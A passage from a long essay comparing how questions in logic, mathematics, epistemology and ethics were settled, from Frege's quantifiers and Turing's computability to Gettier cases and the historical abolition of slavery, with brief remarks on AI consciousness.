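A sound theory of infinite sums does not show that real space obeys it. Even ordinary addition can fail to describe things, since a litre of alcohol mixed with a litre of water makes less than two litres. Physicists trying to combine quantum theory with gravity may find that space is not a continuum. Nearly everyone who studies Zeno's argument agrees that it fails, but a minority of philosophers reject the standard account of why. *Unsolvable Problems and Philosophical Progress* (Rapaport, 1982) discusses Benson Mates, a sceptic who thought the great problems of philosophy insoluble but treated Zeno's as a model of a soluble one. Rapaport replied that the solution to Zeno's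 problem also depends on premises, which happen to fit the modern picture of the world but would not have fitted Zeno's.

### "Everyone loves someone"

Aristotle also founded the study of valid inference around 350 BCE. An inference is valid if its conclusion can't be false when its premises are true. Aristotle's syllogisms use statements of four forms: all A are B, no A are B, some A are B, and some A are not B. "All Greeks are mortal, and all Athenians are Greeks, so all Athenians are mortal" is valid because of its form, whatever the three terms are.

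"Someone is loved by everyone" implies "everyone loves someone", but the reverse inference is invalid. To fit these statements into Aristotle's forms, one has to rewrite them as "some people are loved-by-everyone" and "all people are lovers-of-someone". Each hyphenated phrase then works as a single term, like "Greek" or "mortal", so the forms don't show that both contain the relation of loving. Aristotle's theory therefore can't show that the first inference is valid or that the reverse is invalid. The invalid inference is also tempting in more serious arguments, as when someone moves from "everything has a cause" to "one thing is the cause of everything".

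Medieval logicians devised rules for what a word stands for in different positions in a sentence, which handled many examples one by one but gave no general method. In 1787 Immanuel Kant wrote that logic had not taken a step forward since Aristotle and seemed to be complete. In 1847 George Boole turned much of logic into algebra, but his algebra covered classes and not relations between things. That same year Augustus De Morgan pointed out that no syllogism leads from "man is animal" to "the head of a man is the head of an animal", though the inference is plainly valid.

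Gottlob Frege, a German mathematician, solved the problem in 1879 in a short book called *Begriffsschrift* ("concept script"). He gave up the division of every statement into subject and predicate. He treated "loves" as an expression with two empty places, L(*x*, *y*), and filled the places with quantifiers, which in modern symbols are ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"). The order of the quantifiers then shows which choice depends on which:

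- Everyone loves someone: ∀*x* ∃*y* L(*x*, *y*). For each person there is someone they love, perhaps a different someone each time.
- Someone is loved by everyone: ∃*y* ∀*x* L(*x*, *y*). There is a single person whom every person loves.

The second statement implies the first because, if everyone loves Beth, any person we pick loves Beth and therefore loves someone. The reverse fails in a world of two people who each love only themselves, since everyone there loves someone but there is nobody whom both of them love.

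Few people read Frege's book, partly because its notation was so difficult. Charles Peirce and his student O. H. Mitchell independently invented quantifiers in the 1880s, and Giuseppe Peano and Russell spread their use. By around 1930 the new logic was standard, and Kurt Gödel had proved that its rules are enough to derive every valid inference expressible in its basic form. So even a decisive step took about fifty years to win general acceptance. Some disputes about logic remain, such as whether every statement must be either true or false. In the 2009 survey, 52 percent of philosophers favoured classical logic, the kind that descends from Frege, and 15 percent favoured a rival.

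Kant's verdict and the long acceptance of Aristotle's reply to Zeno both make the record hard to score. Someone scoring it in 1780 might well have counted both questions as settled, based on answers that later thinkers replaced.

### The interrupted game

Two players stake 32 coins each on a game of chance that goes to the first to win three rounds. They have to stop when the score is 2 to 1. How should they divide the 64 coins? According to *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010), this is a moral question, because it asks what would be fair.

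Luca Pacioli, who published a version of the problem in 1494, divided the pot in proportion to the rounds won, which would give the leader 42⅔ coins. Niccolò Tartaglia objected in the following century that this rule would give the whole pot to someone who had won the only round played of a very long game. Tartaglia's own rule considered only the size of the lead and the length of the game, so in a game to 100 it treated a score of 99–89 the same as 65–55. He suspected that any division would give the players grounds for a lawsuit. Girolamo Cardano saw that the division should depend on how many rounds each player still needs. His formula gives the leader the correct 48 coins here, but by luck, since for a lead of 2 to 0 it gives odds of 6 to 1 instead of 7 to 1.

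A gambler, the Chevalier de Méré, brought the problem to Blaise Pascal, who discussed it with Pierre de Fermat in letters in 1654. Pascal imagined one more round. If the player leading 2 to 1 wins it, he takes all 64 coins. If he loses, the score is 2 to 2 and each player takes back 32. The leader is therefore sure of 32 coins, and the players should split the other 32 equally because each has an even chance of winning them, which gives the leader 48 and his opponent 16. Pascal then worked backwards. At 2 to 0, the leader would be entitled to either 64 or 48 after the next round, so he should get 56. At 1 to 0, he would be entitled to either 56 or 32, so he should get 44.

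Fermat counted the ways the remaining rounds could go. At 2 to 1, two more rounds are sure to finish the game. The leader wins in three of the four possible outcomes, so he should get three-quarters of the 64 coins, which is 48 again. In general, if the leader needs *a* more rounds and the opponent needs *b*, the game must end within *n* = *a* + *b* − 1 rounds. The leader's share is the number of ways to win at least *a* of those rounds, divided by 2ⁿ. At 1 to 0, that is 11 out of 16, or 44 coins. Pascal was pleased that "the truth is the same at Toulouse and at Paris", as *Fermat and Pascal on Probability* translates his letter.

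Pascal and Fermat briefly disagreed about a game with three players. Pascal worried that two players could both reach the target in some of the possible continuations, so counting continuations would give the wrong answer. Fermat replied that only the first to reach it wins the stakes, and Pascal was satisfied. Including rounds that would never be played doesn't distort the calculation because, as *Ethics and Finance* (2012) puts it, stopping early is the players' choice and not a feature of the game. Christiaan Huygens published the first textbook on probability within three years.

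The solution to this dispute about fairness was remarkably complete, but it relied on assumptions. Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026), in *On the evolution of the concept of probability*, stress that Pascal and Fermat took all the possible outcomes to be equally likely, and that Huygens postulated that a chance is worth whatever sum would buy the same chance in a fair game. Hardly anyone would reject these premises for two players in equal positions with modest sums at stake, but they are harder to accept elsewhere. Eighteenth-century mathematicians described a coin-tossing game with an infinite expected prize that no sensible person would pay much to play. A bet that would either double the value of the future or destroy it raises the same doubt, so the rule that settled the gamblers' quarrel is still disputed when the stakes are high enough.

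### What a clerk can compute

In 1900, in his tenth problem, Hilbert had asked for a procedure that would settle questions about one kind of equation. In 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a much more ambitious one that would decide whether any given statement in Frege's kind of logic is valid. A mathematician can show that a procedure exists by producing it, but showing that none exists requires first defining what a procedure is.

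Early definitions of a calculable function were too narrow. One covered only the functions that can be built up from adding one, using a standard kind of repetition. In 1928 Ackermann published a function that anyone could calculate by rule but that grows too fast to be built this way. Alonzo Church, an American logician, proposed a definition in the mid-1930s that later proved correct. Gödel, the leading logician of the day, told him it was "thoroughly unsatisfactory", because Church had given no reason to think it captured everything people meant by calculating.

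Alan Turing gave that reason in 1936. He considered what a human clerk does with pencil and squared paper. The clerk can use only a limited number of symbols, because if there were infinitely many, some would look too alike to tell apart. The clerk can take in only so many squares at a glance, shift attention only so far in one step, and be in only a limited number of states of mind. The clerk's next step therefore depends on the current state of mind and the symbols in view, and a finite table can list every case. The table for adding one to a row of strokes has two lines: if the square holds a stroke, move right, and if it is blank, write a stroke and stop. Turing claimed that a table of this kind can do anything a clerk can do by following rules.

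The definition made it possible to prove that no machine can solve certain problems. The standard proof, a later simplification, supposes that a machine H could determine, for any machine, whether it would ever stop when given a description of itself. Someone could then use H to build a machine D that takes a machine's description, runs for ever if H predicts that the machine would stop, and stops if H predicts that it wouldn't. When D is given its own description, H's prediction is wrong either way, so H can't exist. Turing showed that a procedure of the kind Hilbert and Ackermann wanted would yield something like H, so that procedure can't exist either.

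Definitions of everyday notions seldom win near-universal acceptance, but Turing's definition of calculation by rule did, for several reasons, and Gödel was among those it persuaded. Turing derived it from facts about how clerks calculate that anyone could check. He also proved that his definition and Church's pick out exactly the same functions, and Emil Post had independently arrived at almost the same idea. In ninety years, nobody has produced a calculation that people can do by rule and a Turing machine can't.

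Turing analysed what a human clerk can compute by following rules, which leaves open what other things could compute. A machine that could finish infinitely many steps in two minutes, like the person switching Thomson's lamp, could find out whether any given ordinary machine ever stops by running all of its steps. The analysis also doesn't settle whether carrying out the right computation is enough for thought or experience, and philosophers of mind still disagree widely about that.

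### Ten coins in a pocket

In Plato's *Theaetetus*, from around 370 BCE, Socrates asks what knowledge is. He argues that true opinion is not enough, since a clever speech may persuade a juror of the truth. He considers adding that the person must be able to give an account, but can't find a satisfactory meaning for "account". In the 1950s, A. J. Ayer in Britain and Roderick Chisholm in the United States gave definitions that philosophers soon summarised in three conditions: you know something if it is true, you believe it, and you have a good justification for believing it.

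In a three-page paper in 1963, Edmund Gettier refuted the view that knowledge is justified true belief. In one of his examples, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get it, and he has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. He infers that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith will get the job, and he too has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know it. His belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because he is right by luck.

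Most philosophers soon accepted that the three conditions are not enough, but they have never agreed on what to add. One proposal was that the belief must not rest on a falsehood, as Smith's does. A challenge to this proposal is the case of a driver in an area full of painted barn fronts who happens to look at the only real barn and thinks "that's a barn". He doesn't infer this from a falsehood, yet many people deny that he knows it.

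Gettier's contribution was to use a very old kind of example against an exact definition of knowledge. In eighth-century India, Dharmottara described a traveller who takes a mirage for water at a spot where, by chance, there is water under a rock. Russell came close to Gettier's argument in *The Problems of Philosophy*, with a man who rightly believes that the late prime minister's name began with a B, but only because he is thinking of the wrong man, whose name also begins with a B.

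### The waits compared

The table gives two waits for each case, one from the first known statement of the puzzle and one from when somebody posed the question precisely enough to recognise an answer. The ancient dates are approximate.

| Question | First stated | Posed precisely | Decisive step | Years from first statement | Years from precise question | What ended the dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
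| Does Zeno's argument show that Achilles can't catch the tortoise? | 460 BCE | 1734 (Berkeley) | 1872 (Dedekind) | 2,330 | 138 | Theories of limits and infinite sets |
| Which inferences about relations are valid? | 350 BCE | 1847 (De Morgan) | 1879 (Frege) | 2,230 | 32 | New formal language |
| How should players divide the stakes? | 1494 | 1494 (Pacioli) | 1654 (Pascal, Fermat) | 160 | 160 | Calculation |
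| What can a clerk compute by rule? | 1900 | 1928 (Hilbert, Ackermann) | 1936 (Turing) | 36 | 8 | Definition and proof |
| Is justified true belief always knowledge? | 370 BCE | 1956 (Ayer) | 1963 (Gettier) | 2,330 | 7 | Counterexample |

The median of the longer waits is about 2,230 years, and the median of the shorter ones is 32. The longer waits make inquiry look slower than it was, because for many of those centuries hardly anyone worked on the question or had the tools to answer it. The shorter waits make it look faster, because they rely on hindsight. Nobody could have known in 1847 that De Morgan had asked the right question, and many precise questions from the same decades are still unanswered. The waits also end at the decisive step rather than at general acceptance, which came about fifty years later in Frege's case.

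Four of the five disputes ended with a piece of mathematics and one with a counterexample. But this could reflect the choice of cases, since a list that begins with logic and mathematics will contain formal methods. A fairer test would use examples that somebody else collected.

### Chalmers's poll and Stoljar's solved problems

In a footnote to *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers reports an informal internet poll that asked philosophers for arguments that nearly all philosophers regard as establishing their conclusions. The footnote lists fifteen candidates, and the main text discusses two more, Gettier's case and David Lewis's theorem about conditional probability. Chalmers observes that the great majority are arguments against some fairly specific view. Only four of the seventeen have what he calls a positive flavour. They are Descartes's proof of his own existence,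 Hilary Putnam's argument that the meaning of a word depends partly on the speaker's surroundings, Saul Kripke's case for necessary truths that people can discover only by experience, and the argument from evil for atheism. Two of these conclusions fall well short of near-universal agreement in Chalmers's own survey, where 73 percent of philosophers favoured atheism and 51 percent favoured the view of mental content closest to Putnam's.

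About five of the seventeen arguments rely on mathematics or established science, including Gödel's theorem against one version of the view that mathematics is a formal game, and Russell's discovery of a contradiction in Frege's later system. About nine rely on a real or imaginary case that a theory gets wrong, and three fit neither description. This rough sorting gives some support to the idea that most settled questions were settled by formal results or counterexamples. The poll was casual, and several of its arguments still have respectable opponents, so it probably overstates the number of decisive arguments.

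The two problems that Stoljar counts as solved fit the pattern less neatly. No counterexample or theorem forced anyone to give up Descartes's view of matter as extension. Philosophers dropped Hume's demand for logical proof as they came to accept that a premise can also support a conclusion by making it probable enough, an idea that owes a good deal to Pascal and Fermat. D. C. Stove, whom Stoljar quotes, compared giving up the demand to waking from a nightmare. Changes like these are gradual, and it is much harder to say when one has finished or to be sure that a better reason caused it.

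Stoljar's third example is consciousness. He thinks philosophers now have a better account of conscious states, because most accept that these states consist in being aware of properties and not merely in having them. Someone who sees a ripe tomato is aware of redness, but nothing in her mind needs to be red. Most critics deny only that the account holds for every conscious state. Stoljar offers this as progress of a positive kind, and it may be, but we can accept the account without knowing which things are aware.

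### How far ethics and consciousness resemble these cases

In all five cases people could check the answer more easily than they could find it. Once Turing had described his clerk, any mathematician could try to think of a rule that the clerk couldn't follow. The test worked because everyone already agreed on thousands of examples of following a rule, and because the clerk's work is visible on the page. People agree on examples of consciousness only in human beings and some animals, not in the AI systems and very simple creatures for which they need a definition. They also can't see someone else's experience the way they can see the clerk's work.

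Le Mouël and colleagues point out that probability theory presupposes well-defined propositions. It measures uncertainty about facts, not vagueness in the concepts that describe them. If "conscious" has no sharp boundary, using Pascal's method to act on a 10 percent chance that a system is conscious would leave part of the difficulty unaddressed.

In ethics, the difficulty is getting people to accept the premises. Rapaport holds that every solution is conditional on accepting certain principles. On this view, mathematical problems look more soluble than philosophical ones only because people accept their principles more readily. Population ethics fits this well. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no way of ranking populations can satisfy all of a short list of conditions that most people find plausible, including one that rules out a version of the repugnant conclusion. His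 proofs are as rigorous as Turing's. They ended the search for a theory without drawbacks, but they don't settle which condition to give up, and philosophers who start with different convictions give up different ones.

Counterexamples lose force for a similar reason. One argument in Chalmers's poll concerns a surgeon who could kill a healthy person and use the organs to save others. Simple utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, seems to imply that the surgeon should do it. Most people take this as a refutation, but a utilitarian can accept the conclusion or switch to a version on which people should follow rules that usually have the best results. Chalmers thinks that critics normally eliminate a crude version of a theory, its defenders build a subtler one, and the big disagreement survives. Gettier's target was a single exact definition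 with no other version to fall back on, and few people's way of life depended on it.

Still, eliminating crude theories may be very useful to people who have to decide how to treat AI systems. One argument from the poll is that a perfect actor could behave exactly like someone in pain without feeling any, so pain is not just a pattern of behaviour. Another is that animals with very different brains from ours could presumably feel pain, so pain is not just one kind of human brain state. Together, these arguments imply that neither an AI system's fluent complaints nor its lack of neurons is enough for a government to decide whether it can suffer. That is a reason to be careful before creating many such systems, but it doesn't show how to treat the ones that already exist.

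## Moral questions: how slavery came to be condemned, and what philosophers missed

In the cases from logic and mathematics, people took a long time to find an answer but accepted it within a few decades. Critics of slavery had a good argument very early, yet for well over a thousand years most people who heard such arguments, including many philosophers, continued to accept slavery. Every country has now outlawed it, and few large moral questions are as clearly settled, so slavery is a good case for studying how moral errors end.

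### Aristotle's natural slaves

Aristotle wrote the oldest surviving philosophical defence of slavery in the *Politics*, probably in the 330s or 320s BCE. He was answering critics who, he reported, thought slavery unjust because only law and force make one person a slave and another free. One of them may have been the orator Alcidamas, whom an ancient commentator credits with saying that nature has made nobody a slave.

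Aristotle replied that wherever several parts make up a whole, one part rules and another obeys, and both benefit, as when the soul rules the body or people tame animals. He claimed that some human beings differ from others as much as the body differs from the soul, because they can follow reasoning but can't work out for themselves what to do. He concluded that such people are slaves by nature and benefit from having a master.

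Aristotle gave no good evidence that natural slaves exist. Slaves in Athens ran workshops and looked after their owners' children, and Pasion, a former slave, became one of the city's richest bankers. Aristotle offered no way to recognise a natural slave. He admitted that nature means to give slaves and free people different bodies but often fails, and that a soul is harder to see than a body. His conclusion also didn't fit the slaves around him. Many were captives or the children of captives, and he conceded that war can enslave people who don't deserve it. He relied on the common Greek opinion that foreigners were slavish, which is what he needed to prove. Later in the *Politics* he recommended promising slaves their freedom as a reward, which makes little sense for people who need a master.

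A careful reader in Aristotle's time could have found all these gaps without any modern values, yet Aristotle, who founded logic, left them open. Skill in reasoning seems to do little to protect thinkers from moral error when their whole way of life depends on the conclusion.

### A sermon and a royal inquiry

Around 380 CE, Gregory, bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey, preached on a passage of Ecclesiastes in which a rich man boasts of buying slaves. Gregory said that God gave human beings power over animals but not over one another. He asked what price could buy a person made in God's image, when the whole world would not be payment enough. He added that a bill of sale changes nothing in the person sold, since master and slave breathe the same air, feel the same pains and turn into the same dust.

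Gregory attacked owning people as such, where other ancient moralists usually attacked cruelty to slaves. But he proposed no law and started no movement. His brother Basil, also a bishop, thought some people were better off as the slaves of wiser ones, and a generation later Augustine explained slavery as a punishment for sin. Gregory's listeners already believed that God had made every human being in his image, but they still did not conclude that owning people was wrong. Rapaport's point that philosophical solutions depend on accepting certain principles therefore does not explain this failure.

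Aristotle's theory came back into politics after the Spanish conquests in America. In 1550 the emperor Charles V ordered a halt to new conquests and summoned a panel of theologians and jurists to Valladolid to consider whether Spain could justly make war on the American peoples before preaching to them. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, who had translated the *Politics* into Latin, argued that it could. He claimed that the Indians had committed grave sins such as idolatry, that they were natural slaves who ought to obey wiser people, that war would protect the innocent from human sacrifice, and that conquest would make it easier to spread the faith.

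Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican friar who had once held Indian labourers, read out his answer over five days. He divided "barbarians" into several kinds. He argued that any nation, including Spain, can behave barbarously, and that a people without writing can still govern itself well. Only people without any law or society would fit Aristotle's description, and he thought such people were rare freaks of nature. The Indians had cities, laws, rulers and skilled crafts. He also argued that the Church had no authority to punish unbelievers who had never accepted its teaching, and that war would kill far more innocent people than sacrifice did. He tried to explain the sacrifices as people offering the most precious thing they had to what they sincerely took to be God.

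The judges met again in 1551 and never issued a joint verdict. Las Casas did better than Sepúlveda on nearly every point, but he did not challenge Aristotle's category of natural slaves and disputed only who belonged in it. He was the best-known moral reformer of the century, yet as a younger man he had proposed importing African slaves to spare the Indians. He later condemned this in his *History of the Indies*, but the book was not printed until 1875, so most of his readers never learned that he had changed his mind.

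### Locke and the excuse of the just war

John Locke opened his *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) by calling slavery a "vile and miserable" condition. He also held shares in the Royal African Company, which traded in slaves. As secretary to the proprietors of the Carolina colony, he helped prepare a constitution that gave every freeman "absolute power and authority" over his black slaves, though scholars disagree about how much of it he wrote.

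Locke's theory allowed slavery only for someone who fights an unjust war and loses. Such a person has forfeited his life, so the victor may delay killing him and make use of him. Locke denied that this power extends to the captive's children, yet plantation slavery passed from mother to child. Most of the farmers and villagers whom African raiders sold had started no war. Nearly all colonial slavery was therefore unjust by Locke's own principles, but he never said so in print.

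Eighteenth-century philosophers had a mixed record too. David Hume wrote in a footnote of 1753 that he suspected black people were naturally inferior to white people, and defenders of slavery quoted him. James Beattie, a lesser Scottish philosopher, answered in 1770 that Britons had been just as "savage" two thousand years earlier, and that nobody could judge a people's talents from those he had seen in slavery. Montesquieu had already ridiculed the usual excuses for slavery in 1748. In the interview *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown says that mid-century critics came to treat the claim that slaves were captives from a just war as a convenient fiction. Argument clearly removed a bad justification in this case, roughly sixty years after Locke's book.

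### From petition to law

In 1776 a member of the British Parliament introduced a bill against the slave trade, calling the trade "contrary to the laws of God, and the rights of man", as Jenny Martinez recounts in *Slave Trade on Trial*. The bill failed. Quakers petitioned Parliament in 1783, and in 1787 campaigners founded the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the African Slave Trade, which circulated a diagram of the slave ship *Brookes* with 454 people packed into its hold. Also in 1787, Ottobah Cugoano, who had been a slave in the Caribbean, published a book in London demanding an end to slavery itself, which the Society had not asked for. By 1792 Parliament had received 519 petitions against the trade.

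The House of Commons had rejected a ban on the slave trade by 163 votes to 88 in 1791, and further motions failed until Parliament passed one in 1807. According to Brown, abolitionists expected slavery to wither once the supply of captives stopped, but it didn't. In 1833, after a large revolt in Jamaica, Parliament freed more than 800,000 people in the colonies, though most had to work for their former owners as "apprentices" until 1838. Parliament paid the slaveholders £20 million but did not compensate the people it freed.

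Slaves in the French colony of Saint-Domingue revolted in 1791 and won their freedom. They then defeated Napoleon's attempt to enslave them again, and founded Haiti in 1804. France ended slavery in its other colonies in 1848. The United States abolished it in 1865, after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Cuba abolished it in 1886 and Brazil in 1888.

### Did argument end the trade?

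The historian Eric Williams thought Britain abolished slavery mainly out of economic interest. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that the sugar islands declined after American independence, and that British industrialists who wanted free trade turned against the planters once the planters' protected market became a burden on industry.

If economic decline ended the slave trade, the trade should have been shrinking before 1807, and those who voted to abolish it should have expected to gain. If moral argument ended it, the trade could have been thriving, supporters of abolition should have been willing to lose money, and legislators should have voted with their convictions when these conflicted with their interests. Whatever the cause, it must also have changed shortly before the law did, because a constant factor can't explain why the law changed when it did.

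The economic evidence is against Eric Williams's theory. Seymour Drescher argued against it in *Econocide* (1977), whose title suggests that Britain committed economic suicide by abolishing a profitable trade. Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) reports that British ships carried 52 percent of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, that British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–06, and that both shares were rising. By 1850 Britain's share of world sugar had dropped to 15 percent. Brown agrees that the abolition movement arose when the trade was at its height.

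Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain about 1.8 percent of its national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 British people died in it, mostly from disease. The items in their cost table add up to 1.95 percent, and match the stated total only if lost exports to West Africa are left out, so the estimate is only precise enough to say "a little under 2 percent". Direct spending on suppression and on compensating the planters made up only 0.14 percentage points. The largest item, 0.55 points, is the business Britain lost by no longer trading in slaves or supplying slave traders. Most of the cost is therefore lost income, which depends on a guess about how large the trade would otherwise have been, and few voters would have felt it as they felt a tax.

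Still, many supporters knew that abolition would cost them something. In 1789, 769 cutlers from Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports a study by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan of parliamentary votes on whether to withdraw the naval patrols off Africa, which at their peak took up more than 14 percent of the fleet. The study found that ideology was the main factor in support for the patrols. But in 1846 Parliament ended the tariff advantage for sugar grown by free workers, and Britons went back to buying the cheaper sugar that slaves grew in Cuba and Brazil.

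Moral argument alone can't explain the timing, though. Kaufmann and Pape say that most Britons had long thought slavery immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, yet hardly anyone acted on that belief before the 1780s. Brown distinguishes holding a view from feeling compelled to act on it, and thinks people usually do only the first. In his account, the American Revolution changed that, because Britons and Americans began to blame each other for slavery and use the issue as a political weapon. He also holds that nearly all the abolitionists had some other purpose that mattered to them at least as much, though he doesn't think this made them insincere.

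Kaufmann and Pape argue that the driving force behind abolition was religious. The Protestant Dissenters, who worshipped outside the established Church, saw slavery as one of several national sins for which God would punish England. The three largest Dissenting groups made up only about 3.5 percent of adults in 1807, but they succeeded because the main parties were closely balanced and needed their support, above all in the election of 1832. If they are right, people acted on an argument about divine punishment that few philosophers today would accept, and the argument those philosophers do accept had persuaded the public decades earlier without leading it to act.

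Other historians give more weight to the slaves. Afua Hirsch, in *The myth of Britain's 'clean break' with slavery* (2020), presents the 1833 Act as a victory led by black campaigners. Robin Blackburn's *Gunboat Abolitionism* points to Haiti, which became Britain's ally because of the renewed war with France, and to London's wish to keep the Americans from taking the moral credit by banning slave imports first.

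A weaker form of Eric Williams's theory survives. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants argues that abolitionists could succeed only once wage labour offered a workable alternative to slavery. Aristotle had remarked that masters would need no slaves if looms could weave by themselves. The new economic system made a world without slavery easier to imagine, though it did not make slavery unprofitable. Most plausibly, moral argument gave the change its direction, while a political accident, an organised minority and an economic alternative determined when it happened. This account gives little reason to expect people in power to act on the results of inquiry simply because the results are good.

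### Two early arguments that changed nothing

François Poullain de la Barre, a French follower of Descartes, published *On the Equality of the Two Sexes* in 1673. He applied Descartes's rule of accepting nothing on custom alone to the belief that women are inferior. He argued that mind and body are distinct, so the mind has no sex, and that women's brains and senses work as men's do. In his view, women knew less because men had kept them out of schools, and he saw no reason why they should not be professors, judges or generals. He also warned that men who write about women are both judge and party to the case. Almost nobody replied, so in 1675 he published the opposing arguments himself, and French women did not get the vote until 1944.

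Jeremy Bentham, the founder of modern utilitarianism, wrote an essay around 1785 against punishing sex between men, which was then a hanging offence in England. He asked for evidence of each harm that people alleged. He argued that the act caused no pain to those who consented to it, and that if the law punished it for threatening the size of the population, it should punish celibate monks first. He thought other people's disgust alone could not justify punishment, since a majority could then punish any taste it disliked. He feared for his reputation and kept the essay to himself. Scholars first published it in 1978, eleven years after Parliament legalised sex between men in private in England and Wales.

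Bentham's argument was sound, but France had dropped the offence from its criminal code in 1791 without the help of his essay, and the essay couldn't have helped in England because nobody could read it. Poullain's book is the better test because it was on sale.

| Change in law | Early argument | Organised campaign | Law | Years from argument | Years from campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of slavery in most British colonies | c. 380 (Gregory) | 1787 | 1833 | 1,450 | 46 |
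| End of slavery in Brazil | c. 380 (Gregory) | 1880 | 1888 | 1,510 | 8 |
| Votes for women in France | 1673 (Poullain) | 1876 | 1944 | 271 | 68 |
| Sex between men legal in England and Wales | c. 1785 (Bentham) | 1958 | 1967 | 182 | 9 |

In each row, the wait from the argument to the campaign is far longer than the wait from the campaign to the law. The campaign dates are those of the first lasting national society in each case, and other choices would shift them somewhat. The last column makes campaigns look more effective than they are, because the table leaves out those that failed, and people tend to organise when they already see a chance of winning. Still, unlike with Turing and Frege, most of the delay in these moral cases came after somebody had found a good argument, so finding good arguments faster would have removed only a small part of it.

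### Does liberal convergence track the truth?

Michael Huemer, a philosopher who defends moral realism, reads the same history much more hopefully. Many sceptics hold that evolution, emotion and upbringing cause our moral beliefs, so we have no reason to think we know any moral truths, even if they exist. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) replies that these causes can't explain a long trend towards liberal values, by which he means recognising people as moral equals, respecting individual dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion.

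His evidence covers much more than slavery. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Torture as a method of investigation, colonial conquest, legal segregation and the exclusion of women from voting have all lost respectability. He argues that genes change too slowly to explain shifts like the fall of racist laws in the United States in the 1960s. Culture explains why a child today learns that slavery is wrong, but not why so many cultures moved the same way on so many issues at once.

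Huemer's own explanation is that small corrections add up over centuries. People have some ability to see moral truths by reason, but they are also biased. In every generation a few people are slightly less biased than the rest and can see slightly past the accepted view. They tend to argue better and to hold influential jobs, so they shift opinion a little, and the next generation of reformers starts from there. Locke, for example, defended toleration for other religions but not for atheists, and later reformers went further.

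This explains why moral progress is slow, but it relies on Huemer's doubtful assumption that people tend to abolish practices they generally regard as seriously unjust. Brown's account of Britain before the 1780s describes a counterexample that lasted for decades. Adding "eventually" could repair the claim, but then it would no longer predict much.

Jeroen Hopster argues in *Explaining historical moral convergence* (2019) that moral changes in different societies were connected. Chance would be a poor explanation if fifty societies had given up slavery independently, but societies copied, pressured and sometimes forced one another. Movements against slavery and for women's rights borrowed each other's language of rights, and after 1945 many states signed the same declarations. Hopster adds that the demand to treat like cases alike can widen people's moral concern even if no moral facts exist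 independently of us. *Testing Moral Progress*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, argues that rising wealth predicts the change in values better than a slow discovery of moral truth does.

Slavery fits Hopster's account well. Brown thinks no country abolished slavery without Britain's example or force, and that it might otherwise have lasted far into the twentieth century. He overstates this, since Haiti's slaves freed themselves and several northern American states passed abolition laws before Britain did. But forty-nine abolitions on a chart may include only a handful of independent cases. That weakens Huemer's inference a good deal but doesn't refute it, because a truth can also spread by imitation, as the germ theory of disease did. About 62 percent of philosophers in a 2020 survey accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but the history of abolition is not a strong reason to accept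 it.

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell explain why moral progress sometimes reverses. They focus on inclusiveness, meaning how wide a range of beings people think deserve moral concern. They propose that humans evolved to narrow this range in response to signs of disease, scarcity or attack by outsiders, and that safety lets them widen it. They therefore call inclusive morality a "luxury good", likely to be widespread and stable only in very favourable conditions. The gains can be lost if harsh conditions return, or if people merely believe they have, so a demagogue can produce the same effect.

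Safety only makes inclusiveness possible. To explain why people use the opportunity, Buchanan and Powell cite what they call open-ended normativity, the ability to examine the rules we live by, change them and act on the change. In his review of *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Allan Gibbard finds their claim about harsh conditions highly plausible and agrees that moral judgments influence societies. But he points out that people can also revise their norms for the worse, and asks what makes one moral thought convincing and another easy to dismiss. Nobody has a good answer, so we can say roughly when moral reflection tends to go well but not why, and we have little basis for predicting where centuries more of it would lead.

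### Judging the past by our own values

Any society that judges history by its own values will find that history has moved towards them. For example, a society might have a 10 percent chance of switching its answer to each of ten yes-or-no moral questions every generation, for no reason at all. On average, its members would share nine answers with their parents' generation, between six and seven with people five generations back, and between five and six with people ten generations back. They would see their ancestors slowly approaching the truth, and their distant descendants would see the same pattern despite holding quite different views.

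Huemer's partial answer is that random switching would not move views on many issues toward a single coherent outlook, or keep doing so for centuries. This is a good reason to reject pure chance, but a steady cause such as growing wealth would also move views in a consistent direction without making them correct.

Huemer's other reply compares morality with science. Someone who believes that the Earth is 4.5 billion years old has usually just trusted the experts of their society, a habit that would have led to error in most past societies. We still say the person knows it, because scientists reached the figure by a reliable process. He says the same about the belief that slavery is wrong. The comparison is fair up to a point, but we can check the reliability of science by its predictions, whereas our evidence that moral reflection is reliable consists mostly of results we already approve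 of.

A better reply judges people of the past by standards they accepted themselves. Aristotle needed a way to identify natural slaves and didn't have one. Locke invested in hereditary slavery, which his own theory condemned. Hume made a claim about human abilities on evidence that he would have rejected in any other subject. Contemporaries such as Beattie noticed some of these failures. Slaves also resisted, ran away and rebelled, so the view that slavery was intolerable is not modern. A defender of slavery who answered that the slaves' view didn't count would have to say why, and would need the evidence that Aristotle lacked. This reply supports the case against slavery quite well, but it helps less with questions such as how large future populations should be, where each side can be fully consistent.

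### The wrong we may be doing now

Evan Williams (2015) argues in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* that our society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without noticing. By this he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing shared by many members of society. His first argument is inductive. Nearly every past society had horrifying blind spots and thought well of itself. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on giving up human sacrifice while they crucified people and kept slaves. It would be a strange coincidence if ours were the first generation to get everything right.

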